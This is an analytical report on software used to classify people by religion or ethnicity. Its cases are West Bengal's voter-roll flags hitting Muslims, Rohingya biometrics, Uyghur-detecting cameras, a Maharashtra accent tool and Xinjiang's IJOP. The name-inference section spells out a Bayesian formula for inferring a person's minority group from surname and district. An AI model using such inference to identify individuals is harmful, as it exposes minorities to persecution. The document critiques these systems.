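The Commission published the rolls as unsearchable scanned images. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, converted 1,281,764 records from six constituencies into searchable data. Muslims were 51.7 percent of these voters but 92.6 percent of those under adjudication. The figures for four of the constituencies are below.

| Constituency | Muslim share of all voters | Muslim share of those under adjudication | Muslim voters under adjudication | Hindu voters under adjudication |
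|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samserganj | 82% | 98.8% | 55.1% | 2.3% |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 97.4% | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 97.4% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 61.6% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

Manikchak is the most useful of these because its Hindu and Muslim populations are almost equal. There, 63,689 of 125,941 Muslim voters (50.6 percent) were under adjudication, compared with 1,524 of 127,820 Hindu voters (1.2 percent). A Muslim voter was therefore 42 times as likely as a Hindu voter to have their vote suspended.

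The rolls do not record religion, so Alt News used AI tools to infer it from each voter's full name and graded each inference by confidence. In the two Kolkata constituencies it studied first, 93.9 percent of the inferences about people under adjudication received the highest confidence grade. The tools surely misclassified some people, but if they did so equally often for voters in and out of adjudication, the errors would have mixed the two groups and made the gap look smaller than it was.

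A bigger problem is that Alt News chose the constituencies, and several are places where many Muslims live and the revision was already controversial. Prothom Alo's *In West Bengal, 65pc Muslim voters excluded in 3rd phase of SIR* reports that Muslims made up 65 percent of the 6.1 million cases across the state. If Muslims are 27 percent of voters, as they are of the population, about one in five Muslim voters was under adjudication, compared with about one in 25 other voters. This fivefold gap is a better measure of the revision as a whole than the twelvefold gap in the six constituencies.

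The Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, compared successive lists from the same places. In Bhabanipur, where Muslims are about 20 percent of the population, it found that they were 23 percent of the people removed as dead, absent or duplicated, 26 percent of the unmapped, and 52 percent of those flagged for logical discrepancies, according to Rediff's *Muslim names in LD lists exceed population share in 4 Kolkata seats* (2026). The institute inferred religion from names, but it used the same method on all three lists, so errors in that method would not easily explain the jump. The India Forum's *How the Invisible Maths of Electoral Roll Revision Altered West Bengal’s Election* (2026) reports a similar contrast across the state, with early deletions rarer in constituencies with more Muslims and deletions after adjudication more common there.

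### Why the flags fell on Muslims

Spelling differences produced most of the flags. Many Bengali Muslims have no fixed family name. "Md" and "Mohammed" are interchangeable, "Begum" or "Khatun" may appear on one document and be missing from another, and Hossain is also spelled Hussain. Researchers at the Sabar Institute found that software could turn the usual Bengali abbreviation of Abdul Jabbar into "Ah! Jabbar". The software also altered names from other groups, such as "Xalxo", the usual spelling of a common surname in the Oraon tribe, which it rendered as "Khalkho". The Wire found name mismatches concentrated in the Gorkha and tribal areas of the north as well as in Muslim areas.

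This explains the direction of the gap better than its size. Hindu names have variants too, such as Chattopadhyay and Chatterjee, yet hardly any Hindus in Manikchak were under adjudication. Muslims in Baharampur presumably spell their names much as Muslims in Manikchak do, but they were about a fifth as likely to be under adjudication. Baharampur's voters may have had better documents, or its officials may have cleared more voters before the judges took over.

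Family size also mattered. Across districts, The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between the Muslim share of the population and the share of voters flagged because too many people had named the same relative. That doesn't prove that the flagged voters were Muslim, but a rule that counts children will catch more people in communities with larger families. In *Documents at the Indian border*, the anthropologist Ray describes meeting a man called Rashid in a village on a river island in Murshidabad. The software had flagged him for having more than five children, although the reported rule started at more than six. He took papers for all five of his children to the hearing, but two of his sons still lost their vote.

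In its reply to the Supreme Court, the Commission defended this rule by citing two voters who appeared to have more than 200 children each and seven who appeared to have more than 100, according to CDJ Legal News' *West Bengal SIR shows ‘logical discrepancies’ that defy scientific possibilities* (2026). Those entries needed checking, but a limit of ten would have caught them all. It would also have spared most of the 2.36 million, because fewer than 9,000 people on the old roll had more than ten voters linked to them.

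Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, is the best available test of whether the rules alone explain what happened. Only about 7 percent of its people are Muslim, yet the software flagged 23.5 million voters there, or 41 percent, well over twice the rate in West Bengal. Most of those flagged must have been Hindus. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission was taken aback by the scale and stopped trying to check everyone it had first flagged. West Bengal was the only state where millions of voters were still under adjudication after the final roll. The same rules therefore led to very different results depending on what officials did next.

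That comparison does not show that the rules were unbiased, because nobody has published the religion of the people flagged in Madhya Pradesh. In Bhabanipur, the imbalance began with the flags: Muslims were 52 percent of the people flagged and 52 percent of those under adjudication. The judges deleted about 19 percent of the Muslims before them and at least 31 percent of the others, so adjudication there reduced the imbalance that the flags had created. In Nandigram, by contrast, 95.5 percent of the people deleted after adjudication were Muslim, according to The India Forum, in a constituency that is about 23 percent Muslim.

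Sabir Ahamed, who founded the Sabar Institute, told Alt News he believed someone had instructed the system to mark Muslim names. His only evidence was that so lopsided a result was improbable, but the five rules could produce a large gap without such an instruction. A state leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that governs India, called the discrepancies "technical issues" and accused the rival Trinamool Congress, which then ran West Bengal, of using religion to divide voters.

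The order of events is more troubling than Ahamed's theory. The mapping test flagged few problems in the Muslim border districts. The Commission then added a second test that flagged many there, and kept using it after researchers had published the imbalance. Meanwhile, Amit Shah, the home minister, had told parliament that his party saw the revision as a way to "detect, delete and deport" infiltrators. These events are consistent with officials keeping a neutral rule because of whom it hurt, but also with a Commission too stubborn to withdraw a badly tested program. Either way, the effect on Muslims looks like indirect discrimination. The Commission has not published a record of when and why it changed each rule, which would be needed to settle the question of intent.

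### Appeals, courts and ration cards

In March 2026 the Supreme Court had 19 tribunals set up for appeals. One of the first people to win an appeal was Mohtab Sheikh, a Congress party candidate who couldn't file his nomination because he was under adjudication. The tribunal found an inconsistency in his father's details but no valid reason to exclude him.

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 75,443 appeals in favour of including a voter and 7,339 against, according to official figures reported by Chatterjee in *West Bengal SIR*. That is 91 percent in favour, but the share of all deletions that were wrong could be well below that and still be scandalous. The tribunals had reached only 2 percent of the appeals, and may have started with the clearest. Some of the 75,443 may also be people who had never lost their vote, because Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme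 Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026) gives 2.22 million appeals for restoring a name and 1.61 million against somebody's inclusion.

The deleted voters missed the election, which the BJP won with 207 of 294 seats. In 49 seats, the number of people deleted after adjudication exceeded the winning margin. The India Forum estimated that if everyone deleted at any stage had been able to vote, and had voted as their constituency did in 2021, the BJP would have won 166 seats, still a majority. If they had all voted for the runner-up, which is far less likely, the Trinamool Congress would have kept power.

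On 27 May the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's power to carry out such revisions. Verfassungsblog's *Power Without Oversight* (2026) notes that the petitions were about Bihar, where voting had finished six months earlier. The Commission had not used the discrepancy rules in Bihar, so the judgment did not test them. The court did say that deletion from the roll does not end a person's citizenship.

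The new state government soon extended the consequences of deletion beyond voting. An order of 4 June, obtained by The Reporters' Collective, told officials to check deleted voters and remove them from the list for subsidised food unless they had appealed or applied for citizenship under the Citizenship Amendment Act. That law gives migrants of several religions, but not Islam, a faster route to citizenship. Deleted Muslims could therefore keep their rations only by appealing, while Hindus could also do so by applying for citizenship. A district magistrate expected the state to use the new list for other welfare schemes too. Ray adds that the government ordered "holding centres" for foreigners awaiting deportation, and that at least twelve people were in them by June. She does not say whether any of them had lost their vote in the revision.

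By late November the tribunals had made little progress. At their pace up to August, they would need about ten years just to hear the deleted voters. *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals* (Jain, 2026) reported on voters who said they had received neither a notice nor a reasoned decision. According to Roy, in *West Bengal SIR*, the Supreme Court told the tribunals on 23 November to hear deleted voters first and put off the challenges to other people's inclusion. It also ordered the Commission to add tribunals and asked the state to answer allegations that deleted voters were being refused rations and welfare.

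### Uttar Pradesh and the aimed use of forms

In other states, some people tried the cruder method of filing objections against Muslim voters. Indian voters can file a form objecting to someone else's place on the roll. The Quint interviewed Anjna Devi, a booth-level officer in Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous state. In January 2026, she found an envelope on her doorstep containing forms that asked her to delete seven voters, all Muslims whom the revision had already cleared. In the eastern state of Odisha, The Reporters' Collective found that BJP agents had filed requests against hundreds of Muslim voters in one constituency, many on forms filled in digitally.

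Requests like these can't be matching errors, because somebody read the names on the roll, recognised the Muslim ones and asked the state to remove them. Software made this easier to do in bulk, and in Uttar Pradesh the Commission's own system also produced deletion forms. The Reporters' Collective's *The Electoral Roll Project* reported in October 2026 that the system had generated 87,127 of them without a reason. Within days the state's chief electoral officer had admitted to more than 85,000 and confirmed that there had been mass attempts to delete Muslims. According to National Herald's *ECI finds more ways to cull voters*, he had insisted in April that nobody lost their vote without either an objection or a hearing. That offers voters little reassurance, because their neighbours can file the objection.

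The Reporters' Collective also reported in October that the Commission had no record of the "infiltrators" Shah and the Commission had cited as a reason for the revision. In November, the Collective found that nearly 200,000 people the Commission had declared dead were alive and confirmed as voters for village council elections.

### Rohingya fingerprints

Biometric records, which store physical features such as fingerprints, irises and faces, do not depend on how a name is spelled, so they avoid most of the errors that occurred in West Bengal. But their accuracy can endanger people who have fled a persecuting state.

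In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, into Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees. They took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and issued a card that people needed to get aid. Bangladesh then passed refugees' details to Myanmar so that officials there could check who had lived in the country and might return. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, and that Myanmar had agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

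Human Rights Watch and UNHCR disagree about whether refugees consented to having their data shared with Myanmar. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said that nobody had told them during registration that their data might go to Myanmar. Afterwards they received a receipt in English with a box ticked to show that they agreed, but only three of them could read English. The one who remembered being asked said he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said that staff had asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, had explained the purpose, and had made clear that those who refused would get the same help.

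The accounts of 24 people cannot show how staff treated several hundred thousand, and some of the 24 may have forgotten a question from years before. Even if staff always followed UNHCR's procedure, they were asking refugees who depended on aid for permission to send their details to the government they had fled, at the same desk where the refugees collected their aid cards. Twenty-one of the 24 learned that Myanmar had cleared them to return, and told Human Rights Watch that they then hid in other camps for fear of being sent back. Bangladesh had not forced any of them to return, but they could not get their data back from Myanmar.

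## Inferring ethnicity or religion from faces, names, speech and DNA

Fingerprints can identify a woman at a registration desk as a particular person on a list, but they show that she is Rohingya only if someone has already recorded it. Officials who want to know the ethnicity or religion of a stranger, or of someone whose papers omit it, have to infer the person's group. Developers have built classifiers that do this from faces, names, speech or DNA. Each classifier scores how closely a person resembles people whose group is already recorded, so it fails when outsiders resemble the group or when members of the group don't resemble one another.

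### The "Uyghur" label in Chinese cameras

Software that labels ethnicity takes a picture of a face and returns a category, usually with a confidence score. Companies often sell it alongside face search, but building it takes separate work. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, estimated that developers would need thousands of Uyghur faces sorted by hand, and probably thousands of hours of labour. Healy works for IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry and found most of the documents described here.

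Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, once advertised for image labelers at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute" inside an armed police camp in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. Applicants had to be Han, China's majority ethnic group. Hikvision deleted the advertisements and said the institute did not exist. Healy could not tell which products the labels were meant for.

Chinese police asked for face recognition systems that label people by ethnicity. In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security that listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions such a system should have. The ministry never published that draft, but a similar standard it published the same year called for ethnic labels without naming a group. These requirements are officially recommendations, although a supplier of the standards advised treating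 them as mandatory. Healy quotes three tenders for public camera networks, from Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all outside Xinjiang, that called for software able to pick out Uyghurs.

Chinese police pay for ethnicity inference even though the country's identity cards already state the holder's ethnicity. Inference adds almost nothing once officers know who someone is, but it works on people they have not identified, including a traveller whose picture is too poor for a face search. It also lets an investigator search old footage for a type of person. A patent application by SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, gives the example of looking for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard.

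The best-known document is a confidential test report dated January 2018, which the Chinese technology company Huawei had left on its website. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes how Huawei tested face recognition software from another Chinese company, Megvii, on its own servers and cameras, and recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" and had not been used in the real world, and later said that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said it did not design its products to label ethnic groups, and would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the reporting slander and said that the country's face recognition does not target any particular ethnic group.

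These denials are hard to reconcile with the companies' patent applications. In July 2018 Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied for a patent on a system that would sort passers-by into Han and Uyghur, and in 2019 Megvii filed an application that included a Uyghur category. A patent application is evidence that a company had an idea, and perhaps a prototype, but not that it sold anything. However, Huawei had denied developing such systems as well as selling them.

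Dahua, the second-largest camera maker, had come closer to a finished product. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021), Dahua promised a "real-time warning for Uighurs" in support documents for its police platform, and a separate warning for Uyghurs from elsewhere. Another guide listed a category of "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Dahua had said a few months earlier that it sold no products with an ethnicity-focused recognition function, and it did not answer the newspaper's questions. The newspaper could not establish whether any police force had used the warnings.

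Hikvision's website once listed a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han. After IPVM reported this in 2019, the company told a Danish newspaper that it had removed its minority recognition function through a software update, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*. In July 2022 it again said it had stopped. But The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that in December 2022 a county on the island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision software with Uyghur detection. Hikvision was not the contractor, and the specification does not prove that the software was delivered. Still, the local government evidently believed it could buy the function, and an IPVM specialist said it was part of the product's standard configuration.

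According to Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*, the software in that contract sorted people into "unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur". China officially recognises 55 minorities, but the software had a label for only one. Tiandy, another Chinese camera maker, offered developers a list of races consisting of "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". Both lists single out Uyghurs, which a general interest in demographics would not explain.

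The documents contain much less information about how widely police use the labels. IPVM counted about a dozen Chinese police departments that had deployed them by 2020. The German outlet Table.Media reported more recent tenders for software to identify Uyghurs in cities such as Shanghai and Chengdu, according to the OECD's *China's AI Surveillance of Uyghurs Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The market has also extended beyond cameras and Chinese companies. Alibaba's cloud division offered websites a tool that could flag pictures of Uyghur faces for review. In 2019 the American company Dell advertised a laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition", made with the Chinese firm Yitu, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Denver Gazette. Dell told the Associated Press that it conducts rigorous checks to comply with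 US export controls.

The only accuracy figures come from buyers and sellers of the technology. Hikvision claimed that its camera was at least 90 percent accurate at identifying ethnicity, the same figure it gave for detecting hats. IPVM reported that the 2017 draft police guidelines required only 70 percent. In a sample answer from Kingsoft, a Chinese cloud company, the software gave a face a 48.7 percent confidence score for being Uyghur. IPVM expected serious errors because ethnicity is harder to detect than glasses, which sit in a predictable place on a face, while the differences between Uyghurs and their neighbours are subtle and street cameras capture them badly. Many of the people mistaken for Uyghurs are probably Kazakhs, Uzbeks or Han people with unusual features.

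A beard or headscarf may suggest a person's religion, though the face itself does not show it. Dahua's software for developers included beard analysis. An operator who wants to record religion itself can more easily type it in. IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* describes a guide to a security platform for housing estates, in which the sample resident's record listed both his ethnicity and his religion.

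### Names and addresses

Inference from names needs no camera, and it works on any list. The program uses a table that gives, for each name, the share of its bearers who belong to each group. Many names tell it little by themselves, so a common method adds the person's place of residence, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(M | s, d) = P(M | s) × P(d | M) ÷ [P(M | s) × P(d | M) + P(O | s) × P(d | O)]

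Here M is the minority, O is everyone else, s is the surname and d is the district. P(M | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the minority, and P(d | M) is the share of the minority who live in that district.

Suppose that 30 percent of people with the invented surname Tavari belong to a minority, and that one district is home to 10 percent of the minority but only 1 percent of everyone else. For a Tavari who lives there, the top of the formula is 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.030, and the bottom is 0.030 plus 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.037. The probability of belonging to the minority is therefore 81 percent. For a Tavari in a district with 1 percent of the minority and 4 percent of everyone else, the difference in address alone lowers the probability to 10 percent.

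The method depends on names that differ between groups. The Merrin, the invented minority of 40,000 in a country of five million, share their neighbours' surnames, so every surname gives the same starting estimate of 0.8 percent that someone is Merrin. Living in the first district raises that only to about 7 percent. Real groups share some names but not others. In Bengal, both Hindus and Muslims have surnames such as Mondal and Biswas, so a program that also reads first names and fathers' names will do much better there than one that reads only surnames.

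The formula also assumes that, within each group, people with a given surname are distributed across the districts in the same way as the rest of the group. If most of the non-minority Tavaris lived in one village in the first district, the 81 percent would be much too high. Marriage, conversion and adoption also break the link between name and group, as do families who take a majority name to avoid discrimination. These families matter most to a persecutor because some of them are trying not to be found.

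In the United States, health researchers and regulators have used a version of this method to check whether companies treat racial groups differently when their records omit race. Alt News and the Sabar Institute inferred religion from names for a similar purpose in West Bengal. Errors do limited damage in this work because it relies on totals. If the program gives each of a thousand people an 81 percent chance of belonging to a minority and about 810 do, the total is right even though nobody knows which people don't belong. Police who went to the homes of all thousand, treating each as a member of the minority, would misidentify about 190 people.

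The method also makes published totals more dangerous. A district count identifies nobody by itself, but someone can use it in the formula to infer that a person with an ambiguous name on a phone company's customer list is likely to belong to a minority.

### DNA

Many positions in human DNA come in more than one version, and a version may be common in one population and rare in another. If 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another carry a version, finding it in a sample triples the odds that the person belongs to the first group rather than the second. One such marker is weak evidence, but a program that combines many of them, again by Bayes' rule, can often separate populations whose ancestors lived far apart. It returns either the most likely group or an estimate of how much of the person's ancestry comes from each region.

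The New York Times reported in February 2019 that researchers at China's Ministry of Public Security had, in patent applications from 2013 and 2017, described ways to sort people by ethnicity using genetic material, and that they had compared samples from Uyghurs with samples from other groups. The stated purpose was to infer where an unknown suspect came from. The American biotech firm Thermo Fisher Scientific marketed DNA kits to Chinese police on its website until the Associated Press (2025) contacted it that August. The firm described the kits as designed for minorities including Uyghurs and Tibetans, according to a summary by the technology site Slashdot.

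Uyghurs have both East Asian and West Eurasian ancestry, so distinguishing them from Han people is among the easier tasks for DNA ancestry tests. Distinguishing them from Kazakhs, who have a similar mixture, is harder. A program can assign people only to groups in its reference collection, so it will place a member of any other group in whichever one appears closest. If the form allows only one ethnicity, no answer is correct for children of mixed marriages.

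DNA cannot reveal a person's religion. The Hui, a large Chinese-speaking Muslim people in China, are genetically close to the Han around them, so a test that separates Uyghurs from Han would mostly miss them. Police would also learn nothing new from testing an ordinary Uyghur, whose identity card already lists their ethnicity. The test is useful when police have a bloodstain from an unknown person or suspect that someone's papers are false. In Rwanda, killers who doubted someone's papers asked about the person in the family's home region. A laboratory could settle such doubts without asking neighbours.

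### Speech and the Maharashtra tool

Dialect software cuts a recording into very short slices, measures how much energy each slice carries at different frequencies, and compares the pattern with those in recordings of speakers of known dialects. Some programs also analyze the speaker's word choice. The output is a score for each dialect.

Germany's asylum office introduced such a tool, called DIAS, in 2017, after large numbers of Syrians had arrived, to check applicants' claims about their origins. Maitra (2026) reports in *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities* that several other EU countries and Turkey have since tested the technology and decided it was not mature enough to use. Maitra also summarises an analysis by the researcher Pedro Oliveira, who found that DIAS in effect measured the resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. Resonance depends on the size and shape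 of the mouth and throat as well as on accent. A program that relies on it may partly be sorting people by their anatomy, and it will do worst on dialects for which its developers had few recordings.

Even so, dialect can help the German office check where someone grew up. A man who says he grew up in Aleppo should usually sound like people from Aleppo. Maharashtra, the western Indian state whose capital is Mumbai, instead wants to use speech to determine whether a person is a foreigner.

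In January 2026 Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, announced that the state was developing an AI tool with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay to identify illegal immigrants from Bangladesh and Rohingya. It would analyse tone, speech patterns and choice of words. *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* (Gupta, 2026) put the budget at 30 million rupees and quoted an official who said that the tool would only do the initial screening, after which police would check nationality through documents. Fadnavis had promised during a city election campaign that, with AI, the state would "identify and deport 100% Bangladeshis". He told journalists that the tool had "a success rate of up to 60%" and would be foolproof within six months, according to The Observer Post's *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify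 ‘illegal Bangladeshis’*.

Those six months ended in July. On 8 December 2026 Fadnavis told the state assembly in writing that "steps are being taken" to introduce a voice recognition system to identify Bangladeshis, according to Prokerala's *No record of Rohingyas, Bangladeshis involved in drugs or trafficking in 2026*. The money was to come from a police modernisation scheme. The reported answer did not mention IIT Bombay, so this may be a different project. The Marathi newspaper Prahaar (2026) ran a headline that day announcing the use of AI to find "infiltrators", but the written answer described a plan.

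The state has been deporting people without software that can recognise an accent. According to government figures, Mumbai deported 164 people as illegal Bangladeshis or Rohingya in 2024, 1,061 in 2025 and 1,227 in the first ten months of 2026. Police already had the orders and staff they needed, and somewhere to send people.

### Why an accent does not show nationality

When Britain divided India in 1947, the border between West Bengal and what is now Bangladesh cut through places where people spoke alike. Millions crossed it at partition and around the 1971 war that created Bangladesh, bringing their speech with them. Adil Hossain, a political anthropologist, told Scroll that someone from Nadia, in India, talks the same way as someone from Chuadanga, the neighbouring district in Bangladesh. Iram and Hannan (2026) point out in *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* that people in the Barak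 Valley, in the Indian state of Assam, speak Sylheti, which takes its name from a district of Bangladesh.

Citizenship can also change, or pass to a child, without any effect on speech. A Bangladeshi couple's son who grows up in Mumbai will probably sound like his classmates, while an Indian shoemaker who moved there from Nadia thirty years ago may still sound like someone from Chuadanga in Bangladesh. Better recordings would help a program distinguish the speech of Nadia from that of Kolkata, but not the speech of two villages that sound the same.

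Critics disagree about whom the tool would hurt. Hossain says that accent comes from geography, not religion, and that Hindus and Muslims in the border districts speak the same dialect. Maitra expects the tool to become a test of religion, citing research that the words Bengali Muslims use often match those common in Bangladesh. Both could be right, because Hossain is talking mainly about sound and Maitra about vocabulary. A program that relied on sound would flag people from the border districts whatever their faith, while one that relied on vocabulary would flag Indian Muslims from all over Bengal. Maharashtra has said that its tool will use both, but has not published how much weight it will give each.

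The Rohingya may be easier to recognise because their language is distinct from standard Bengali and few Indian citizens speak it. However, it is close to the speech of Chittagong in south-eastern Bangladesh, so a program could confuse the two. Even correctly identifying a Rohingya speaker would not show whether that person had a right to be in India.

The best argument for the tool is that police already judge people by ear, and do it badly. In June 2025 Maharashtra police picked up four men from West Bengal who lived near Mumbai and pushed them into Bangladesh as illegal immigrants. The men were Indian and later came back. A program doesn't get tired or take bribes, and outsiders can test it. But nobody outside the project has been able to test this one, and IIT Bombay refused to answer Scroll's questions about it. Maitra adds that human assessors make different errors from one another,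 while a program will make the same mistake about everyone who speaks a given dialect. If the software has learned to classify the speech of Nadia as foreign, a man from there will fail every time, whereas if one policeman wrongly suspects him, the next may not.

### What "60 percent" would mean

Fadnavis did not explain what his 60 percent measured. The most natural reading is that the tool correctly sorted 60 percent of the recordings in a test. If the test had two equal groups, random guessing would get 50 percent right. The figure cannot sensibly mean the share of people the tool classifies correctly in ordinary use, because if 2 in 100 were foreigners, a program that called everybody Indian would be right 98 percent of the time. Maitra took the 60 percent for the error rate, which reverses what Fadnavis said.

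Assume, for illustration, that the tool sorts 60 percent of both groups correctly and that 2 in every 100 people police screen are in the target group. If police screen 10,000 people, the tool flags 120 of the 200 who are in the target group and misses 80. It also wrongly flags 40 percent of the other 9,800, or 3,920 people. Of the 4,040 people flagged, only 120, or about 3 in 100, are in the target group, compared with 2 in 100 if police had picked people at random.

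The table repeats the sum for more accurate tools, with the same 10,000 people.

| Share of each group sorted correctly | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 3,920 | 3% |
| 70% | 140 | 2,940 | 5% |
| 90% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 95% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Even at 95 percent accuracy, nearly three in four flags would be wrong. A higher base rate would help considerably. If police screened only people they already suspected, and 20 in 100 of those were targets, about 27 percent of flags would be correct even with the 60 percent tool. But the earlier suspicion would already have raised the share of targets to 20 percent, and the tool would add only the last 7 points. The other 80 people would mostly be Indian Bengalis, whom the tool finds hardest to tell from Bangladeshis, so its accuracy would probably fall. A developer could report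 95 percent accuracy by testing the tool on Bangladeshis and native speakers of Marathi, the main language of Maharashtra, but that figure would be nearly useless in a Bengali neighbourhood of Mumbai.

The same arithmetic applies to camera alerts. In a city where one person in a thousand is Uyghur, if a camera correctly classified 90 percent of Uyghurs and 90 percent of everyone else, more than 99 of every 100 alerts would be false. Police would have to either set the threshold so high that the camera missed many Uyghurs, or use the label mainly to narrow down footage for an officer to watch.

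### Why a persecutor may tolerate the errors

Whether 28 percent is good enough depends on how much harm an official sees in acting against the wrong person (w) and in missing the right one (m). Acting makes sense to him when the chance that he has the right person is greater than w ÷ (w + m). The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Taken literally, that makes w ten times m, so a court should convict only above 91 percent. An official who reverses the ratio will act on anything above 9 percent. The 28 percent chance produced by the 95 percent tool in the example above is therefore far too low for the court to convict, but more than high enough for this official to act.

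Authorities in Xinjiang seem to have reasoned in the second way. Human Rights Watch quotes official documents on detention there as saying that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and concludes that the aim was to detain as many as possible of the people officials found untrustworthy. If officials weigh misses heavily enough, the software no longer affects whom they detain. An official who thought a miss fifty times worse than a wrongful arrest would act on any probability above 2 percent, and in the Maharashtra example he could detain everyone he screened. The US Army did roughly this to Japanese Americans on the West Coast in 1942.

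A government's tolerance for false positives also depends on who they are. When a camera in Shanghai mistakes a Han man for a Uyghur, an officer can check his identity card and let him go, and the police have a reason to keep such mistakes rare because they annoy the majority. In Rwanda, even an extremist broadcaster worried once guards at roadblocks began killing Hutu. The people a Bengali dialect tool wrongly flags would mostly be poor migrants, many of them Muslim, from a group that the governing party already associates with infiltration. Detaining them would lose a government much less support, and could even help it if it wanted to frighten the whole group into leaving.

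The promised document check is supposed to catch these errors, but it depends on people having good papers and police respecting them, and neither is reliable here. Scroll has reported that police in several BJP-ruled states expelled Indian citizens without giving them time to prove their citizenship. Some of the 2.7 million people whom judges struck off West Bengal's electoral roll presumably work in Mumbai and now have one fewer document to show. Iram and Hannan argue that an opaque tool would breach the Indian constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, because a person can't rebut reasoning that nobody will disclose. Even if the tool was barely better than chance, a flag could do harm, because an officer who already wanted to detain someone could say that the tool had flagged him.

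## Combining police data to flag people for detention in Xinjiang and Tibet

Officials in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system, to help them choose whom to detain. The system collects information on everyone in the region and flags some people for investigation. Police could already identify Uyghurs from their identity cards, but had difficulty deciding which people to detain. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, and the authorities held up to a million of them in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible.

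The idea of combining police data took hold after Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi in July 2009. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) puts the dead at nearly 200, most of them Han. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that officials thought the police had missed the warning signs because they could not tell which Uyghurs were separatists or extremists. The regional government set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies in one database, and wanted details of every suspect's relatives going back three generations. After further attacks in several Chinese cities, it began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014. The campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, and the Integrated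 Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) came into use over the following months.

### How a borrowed car becomes a police matter

Some of the data reaches the IJOP automatically. Street cameras supply pictures of faces and number plates, and sensors log the phones and laptops within range. Since July 2016, drivers have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. At some checkpoints people walk through a "data door", which reads identifying numbers from their phones while they think it is checking only their card or face. The platform also uses data on electricity consumption and apparently on parcel deliveries.

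Officials gather the rest in person, much of it in people's homes. According to Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019), their phone app asks for a resident's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation and "religious atmosphere". The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) cites a government figure of 1.1 million officials who have "paired up" with 1.6 million local people since 2016. The officials stayed with families for days at a time, and residents told the UN office that they could not refuse. The authorities also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Police can link this biometric data to the rest of a person's file, but it is unclear how much of it the IJOP uses.

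The platform files what it collects under the person's national identity number. The petrol station, the phone company and the checkpoint all supply the same number, which avoids the spelling mismatches found in West Bengal's voter roll. However, the platform loses track of a man when he drives a cousin's car, uses a SIM card in his son's name or leaves his phone switched off.

Many of the IJOP's flags are for gaps in tracking, which alone are enough to make a person suspicious. The platform flags people whose phone, identity card or car has gone "off-grid", who use a phone or card registered to somebody else, or who have left the district where they are registered. It also flags people who stay abroad "too long" or use an unusual amount of electricity.

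The app also prompts officials to investigate the relatives of people who have a new phone number, cannot be contacted, or left the country three days ago. Rules like these can flag a great many people. If, for example, one resident in 50 gets a new phone number in a year, and each of them has ten relatives on file, the app could flag up to one resident in five solely because a relative got a new number.

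Suppose a farmer lends his car to his cousin, who stops for petrol. The station records the number plate and the cousin's identity card, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) finds that the car belongs to someone else. It sends a "mission" to the phone of an official, who has to find out why the cousin was driving, choose a reason from a menu, and say whether the matter is suspicious enough for the police to investigate further. The form for unusual electricity use works the same way, with a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation". The IJOP app's code contains three possible orders for people the system picks out at a checkpoint: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

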